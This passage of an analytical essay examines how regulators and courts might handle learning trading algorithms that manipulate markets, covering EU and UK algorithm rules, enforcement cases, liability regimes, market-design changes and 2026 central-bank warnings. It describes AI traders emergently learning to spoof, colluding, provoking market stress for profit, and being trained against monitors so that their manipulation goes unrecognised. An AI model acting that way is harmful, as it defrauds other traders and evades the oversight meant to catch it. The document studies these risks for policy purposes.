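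RTS 6 covers an algorithm from development to daily use. The firm must test it in an environment separate from the live market and make sure it doesn't behave in unintended ways. Someone chosen by senior management must approve its release, and the firm must release it cautiously, with limits such as on the number of instruments it trades and the size of its orders. Once it is trading, staff must monitor it in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. The firm must also be able to cancel all its unfilled orders at once, and must run automated surveillance of both orders and trades for manipulation.

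The hypothetical developer, who rewarded a program for profit and never looked at its orders, would have trouble meeting several of these duties. Spoofing is a clear example of unintended behaviour, and a surveillance system that covers orders should have detected that the program's large orders rarely traded. A regulator could penalise the firm for poor testing even if a tribunal decided that manipulation requires intent and that nobody had it.

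A program that keeps learning after its release is a harder case. RTS 6 requires new testing and approval before a "substantial update", but a learning trader may change its policy slightly after every trade. The firm has to either treat every trade as an update or decide when many small changes add up to a substantial one. *The Agentic Regulator* makes the broader complaint that banks validate their models on the assumption that the models won't change afterwards.

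Firms can avoid the difficulty by freezing the policy and treating each retrained version as a new program. A firm that wants its program to keep learning could test it on the same situations every night and require new approval whenever its choices had changed by more than a fixed amount. That amount would be hard to choose, because a single change, such as withdrawing a bid whenever somebody begins to fill it, could matter more than a hundred harmless ones.

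The UK kept its own version of RTS 6 when it left the EU, and its rules go further in naming individuals. Firms must certify each year that the people who approve trading algorithms are fit for the job. The FCA can also penalise a senior manager if the firm breaks a rule in that manager's area and the manager didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. In *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), Jonathan Hall discussed trading programs built on AI. He is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the financial system as a whole. Global Trading's *Monsters in the deep?* reports that Hall warned heads of trading that they would have to answer for such programs if anything went wrong.

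### Two penalties for weak controls

In 2024, American regulators penalised JPMorgan for failing to monitor all of its orders. The Federal Reserve fined the bank about $98 million, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined it $250 million. The CFTC then imposed a $200 million penalty on the bank's securities arm. The CFTC found that billions of order messages from one exchange had never reached the firm's surveillance system between 2014 and 2021. Most came from three algorithmic trading firms that traded there through JPMorgan.

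The CFTC did not have to show that any of these orders was manipulative, or ask what anyone had meant by them. That makes the case a useful precedent for trading algorithms that learn. But it was easy in one respect, because a regulator can count missing messages. If a firm collects every message but its software doesn't recognise a style of spoofing that no human has used before, the regulator has to argue that a reasonable firm would have had better software.

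Two Sigma, an investment firm that trades with computer models, paid $90 million in penalties to the SEC in January 2025. Employees had noticed by March 2019 that colleagues could alter the models' stored settings without approval, but the firm didn't deal with the problem until August 2023. By then, one employee had changed more than a dozen models, and Two Sigma had made trades for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. It repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money.

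This case concerned harm to the firm's own clients, not market manipulation, and a person had changed the models on purpose. But the firm hadn't wanted the changes, and the SEC penalised it for leaving a known weakness in place, much as a regulator might penalise a firm that ignored an alert about its learning trader. Good control over models also matters because, if anyone can quietly change a program's settings, the firm can't show whether the program learned to spoof by itself or someone changed it to do so.

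### Developer, firm or broker

The developer chose the reward and the list of actions, so the developer is often best placed to prevent emergent manipulation. But a developer can be far removed from the trading. Jitesh Thakkar wrote software for Navinder Sarao, a British trader who later pleaded guilty to spoofing. American prosecutors charged Thakkar with conspiracy and with aiding the spoofing. In 2019 the judge acquitted him of conspiracy, the jury could not agree on the other charges, and the prosecutors dropped them. Sarao had at least asked Thakkar for particular features. A developer who supplies a general learning program and never finds out what reward the customer gives it would be even harder to prosecute successfully.

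The firm that deploys the program takes the profit, sees all of its orders and can turn it off. That makes the firm the natural party to hold responsible, but American law has no easy way to hold it liable for the spoofing itself. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, a company is liable for what its employees and agents do within the scope of their work, whether or not its managers knew. This rule would help if an employee had intended to spoof, but a program has no guilty intent to attribute to the firm.

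Gregory Scopino, a legal scholar who has also worked at the CFTC, discussed this gap in *Do Automated Trading Systems Dream of Manipulating the Price of Futures Contracts?* (2015). He argued that offences built around a human state of mind fit automated trading badly, and that the duty to supervise could partly substitute for them. A regulator would then use the firm's files to find out how the firm had monitored its program. The JPMorgan penalty shows that neglecting such a duty can be expensive. The duty's main weaknesses are that it covers only registered firms and that diligent supervision satisfies it. If a firm ran every sensible test and its program began to spoof anyway, the firm would have met its duty and the misled traders would still bear their losses.

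Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays in any case. Suppose a program would earn a firm $60,000 a year but has a 10% chance of learning to manipulate the market, which would cost other traders $1 million. Tests costing $50,000 would reduce that chance to 2%.

| | Firm's expected result | Other traders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|
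| No liability, no tests | +$60,000 | $100,000 |
| Negligence, with tests | +$10,000 | $20,000 |
| Strict liability, with tests | −$10,000 | None, if the firm compensates them |
| Program not used | 0 | None |

The tests cost $50,000 and prevent an expected $80,000 of harm, so a firm that skips them is careless. Under negligence, the firm tests the program, runs it, and keeps $10,000 while others expect to lose $20,000. Under strict liability, the firm does better not to run the program. That is the right result here, because the program does more harm than good even after testing.

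The argument for strict liability is weaker when a firm can't pay. In Byrd's simulated market, the best version of the learning trader earned about $121,000 a day while the fast traders lost about $5 million. A small firm would go bankrupt long before it had compensated anyone, so it would have little reason to prevent losses beyond what it could pay. Regulators could require insurance or minimum capital, but this would favour large firms. Strict liability also spares a court only the question of fault. The court still has to decide whether the orders were manipulation, which means distinguishing the program from an honest market maker.

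In *The Failure of Liability in Modern Markets* (2016), the law professor Yesha Yadav argues that none of the usual liability standards works well for algorithmic trading. Intent is hard to find when a program acts by itself in circumstances nobody foresaw. Negligence is hard to apply because even careful firms make small errors, which fast and connected markets can turn into enormous losses. Strict liability could make firms pay for such large losses that they would stop useful trading.

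Yadav's doubts about negligence are more convincing for a sudden crash than for emergent spoofing. Knight's software did its damage in 45 minutes, but a spoofing program needs to repeat a small gain thousands of times. The firm running it has days or weeks to notice, so a court can ask whether a reasonable firm would have looked. That is easier to judge than whether the firm was careless in failing to foresee the pattern.

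In *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021), Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and H. Siegfried Stiehl argue that opaque, self-learning programs undermine laws that depend on what caused a result as well as who intended it. They consider both tacit collusion and manipulation by one trader.

Their point about causation is strongest when several programs act together. Suppose trend-followers start buying once a price has risen by five cents, and four learning traders each push it up by two. The price rises by eight cents, and the trend-followers buy and lose money. If any one of the four had been absent, the price would still have risen by six cents, enough to trigger the buying, so each firm can truthfully say that the losses would have happened without its program. Courts have ways to deal with this, such as holding all the contributors liable together,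 but these are easier to justify when the defendants knew about each other. The objection is much weaker for a lone spoofer, because an expert can compare the market with and without the spoofer's orders, at least in a simulator.

One advantage of making the broker responsible is that brokers are already registered and can cut off a customer's access. But a broker doesn't have the trained policy or the reward, and a customer who is cut off can find another broker, as the traders in *Da Vinci* did.

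Since each party has different information, *The Agentic Regulator* proposes four layers of oversight. Software next to each trading model would enforce limits within milliseconds, and the firm would supervise all of its models together. Regulators would run their own programs on anonymised data from many firms to look for collusion and other patterns that no single firm can see, and independent auditors would check the other layers. The regulators' layer is the most valuable addition, because the four firms in the example could each have a clean record. But it would depend on complete data from the firms, and JPMorgan's surveillance missed billions of messages for seven years. The proposal would also let firms use the monitoring software to train their models, which risks teaching the models to manipulate in ways the software can't recognise.

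### Changing the market

Regulators and exchanges can also change the market so that manipulation pays less, whether a person or an algorithm attempts it. This doesn't require anyone to be at fault, but everyone who trades bears some of the cost.

| Change | Effect on spoofing | Effect on manipulation through real trades | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch auctions | Large, if the exchange hides waiting orders | Small | Nobody can trade immediately |
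| The same short delay for all messages | Small | None | Slightly slower trading |
| A minimum life for each order | Makes large orders riskier | None | Market makers are stuck with old prices |
| A charge for cancelling | Deters it if the charge is high | None | Honest traders pay too |
| A longer averaging period for a benchmark | None | Makes benchmarks dearer to move | Investors find it harder to trade at the benchmark price |

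In a batch auction, an exchange collects orders for a short time and then fills all matching orders at a single price. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed holding one as often as every tenth of a second in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015). They mainly wanted to end the race to pick off outdated orders. A market maker would have until the end of each period to withdraw an outdated order, and being a few microseconds faster than others would rarely help.

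The effect of batch auctions on spoofing depends on what the exchange publishes. If it keeps all orders secret until they trade, a large fake bid can't mislead anyone. If it publishes the unfilled orders after each auction, a spoofer can leave a large bid just below the market price for just one auction, wait for others to see it, and withdraw it during the next period, when nobody can see the cancellation. Secrecy would prevent this, but honest traders would lose the information too. With batch auctions, investors who need to trade at once, for instance to hedge a position in another market, would also have to wait for the next auction. Taiwan's stock exchange used batch auctions every few seconds for its ordinary trading until March 2020, when it changed to continuous trading like most other exchanges.

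The American exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. Such a delay would not stop Byrd's learning trader from spoofing, because the trader was much faster than its victims. If both were delayed equally, it would still arrive first and could still cancel in time. Some exchanges have instead delayed only the orders that would trade immediately, so that market makers can cancel before anyone trades at an outdated price. This also makes spoofing safer, because a spoofer wants to cancel the large order before anyone can trade with it. The SEC rejected a delay of this kind for Cboe's EDGA exchange in 2020 because it found the different treatment of traders unjustified.

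A minimum life forces traders to leave each order in the book for a set time. The European Parliament voted for half a second in 2012, but the final version of MiFID II left this out. In the half-second record, the bid for 200 shares lasted 400 milliseconds, so its owner would have had to keep it for another 100. If the fall in the futures price meant the shares were now worth $100.95, a fast trader could have sold all 200 to the owner at $101.00, costing the owner $10.

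The spoofer made a dollar from the round. If prices fell like this during one large bid in a hundred, the rule would cost the spoofer ten cents a round on average, so spoofing would remain profitable. A market maker would run the same risk on every order it posted, for a profit of one cent a share, so it would have to quote a wider spread. A much longer minimum would deter more spoofers but also drive out more market makers.

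Charges on cancelled orders have a similar problem. To wipe out the spoofer's one-dollar gain, an exchange would have to charge half a cent for each of the 200 cancelled shares. Suppose an honest market maker cancels 97 of every 100 orders, all of the same size, and earns a cent a share on the other three. It cancels about 32 shares for each one it trades, so a charge of just over 0.03 cents per cancelled share would take its whole profit. The charge needed to stop this spoofer is about sixteen times that.

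MiFID II allows exchanges to charge more for cancelled orders, and to charge more to traders who cancel an unusually large share of their orders. Italy went further in 2013 with a tax of 0.02% on orders that high-frequency traders change or cancel within half a second, once these exceed 60% of their orders. On a bid for 200 shares at $101.00, the tax is $4.04, more than enough to deter the spoofer. Italy exempted market making because the tax would otherwise have driven it away. The exemption requires someone to decide which accounts are really making markets, a judgment the tax seemed to avoid.

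None of these four changes does much about benchmark manipulation, but a longer averaging period can help. The operator of the main currency benchmark lengthened its period from one minute to five in 2015, after banks had manipulated it. In the earlier example, a trader lost $20,000 on shares to add $50,000 to the value of a contract. If the price falls back soon after each purchase, tripling the averaging period means the trader would have to buy for three times as long, losing about $60,000 to gain $50,000. If the purchases shift the price permanently, the trader can buy early in the period and wait, so a longer period helps much less.

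### Rules, guidance and speeches in late 2026

The Market Access Rule, Regulation 166.3, MiFID II and RTS 6 are binding, but most of what regulators have published specifically about AI in trading is not. In a December 2024 advisory, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing rules apply whatever technology they use. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, similarly said in its May 2024 guidance on AI in services for retail investors that a firm's management is responsible for decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. In 2025 the FCA said it did not plan extra rules for AI and would rely on its existing ones.

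In March 2025, IOSCO, the international association of securities regulators, published for comment a report on the uses and risks of AI. Its recommendations bind a firm only if a national regulator turns them into rules. In a 2023 study of Dutch firms that trade their own money, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, found machine learning in 80% to 100% of their trading algorithms. Most of these algorithms predicted prices and didn't learn a whole strategy by trial and error, so the figure is weak evidence of how many learning traders there are.

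The Bank of England has been more willing to discuss manipulation that nobody intended. In an April 2025 report, its Financial Policy Committee (FPC) warned that trading models might learn that they profit more from market stress and act to make such stress more likely, according to News Sniffer's *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*. The FPC also thought that models could help to manipulate a market without their human managers intending or noticing it. That October, Hall told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in markets, according to Commons's *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*. The two positions are compatible, since a program could cheat a few traders in one share every day without threatening the financial system.

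The Bank of England's concern grew during 2026. In April, it was preparing tests of whether AI traders would all sell together in a crisis, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden spoke at a European Central Bank conference about AI and financial stability (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). According to Banking Exchange, she thinks existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and people can't realistically approve everything an agent does. Banking Exchange also cites a Cambridge survey in which 52% of finance firms were already using AI agents, mostly for less risky work than trading.

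Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in a talk at a quantitative finance workshop, published as "Principals and Agents" in the Bank of England's *Speeches*. According to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026), Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity. Later that month, the FPC examined what might happen when agents at different institutions respond to the same information or to each other (Business Quarter, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*, 2026). A speech by one member creates no duties, but the committee can recommend that the FCA make rules, and the FCA must then do so or explain why not.

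The Bank of England has been exploring a "kill switch" for trading (Computer Weekly, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*, 2026). Its governor, Andrew Bailey, called for one in September, ahead of any new regulation (Popowicz, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*, 2026). Firms under RTS 6 must already be able to cancel all their orders at once. A kill switch works well for a program like Knight's, which is obviously broken. But a program that spoofs seems to be working normally and making a profit, so somebody has to recognise the spoofing before the switch is any use.

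In the United States, the most pressing questions in 2026 concerned ordinary investors. Public, an online broker, began letting customers trade through AI agents on 31 March. Robinhood followed on 27 May, and several others had similar products by July, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood (2026) lets customers connect another company's agent, which may place orders without asking them about each one. The broker doesn't guarantee what the agent produces, and warns that the agent's trading may be "difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

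On 23 June, seven Democratic members of Congress sent the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, a letter with thirteen questions about these products and requested answers by 31 July. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, asked what liability AI developers bear, when an agent or its developer has to register, and whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any duties. They also asked whether the SEC had studied the risk that similar agents might manipulate the market, and whether it needed new powers from Congress. In the letter, which has no legal force, they urged the SEC to reconsider a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive technology, which it had withdrawn in June 2025 without adopting.

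Existing law provides some of the answers. If a customer's agent learned to spoof, the customer would have asked only for profit, and the agent's developer might never have seen the orders. The broker would be the easiest party to hold to account. FINRA's rule on disruptive trading also covers a broker that facilitates such trading, and the Market Access Rule applies to whichever broker sends the orders to an exchange. A broker can't escape these duties by telling customers that it doesn't supervise their agents, because it also owes the duties to regulators.

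One retail account is unlikely to mislead many people, because tilting an average order book in Cisco takes about 2,000 shares, far more than most small investors would bid for at once. But a thousand accounts whose agents were built on the same model could do it with two shares each if the agents responded to the same signal at the same moment. No customer would have placed a large order, and an alert set for each account separately would not go off. A broker that handled all thousand accounts could see the pattern by adding their orders together.
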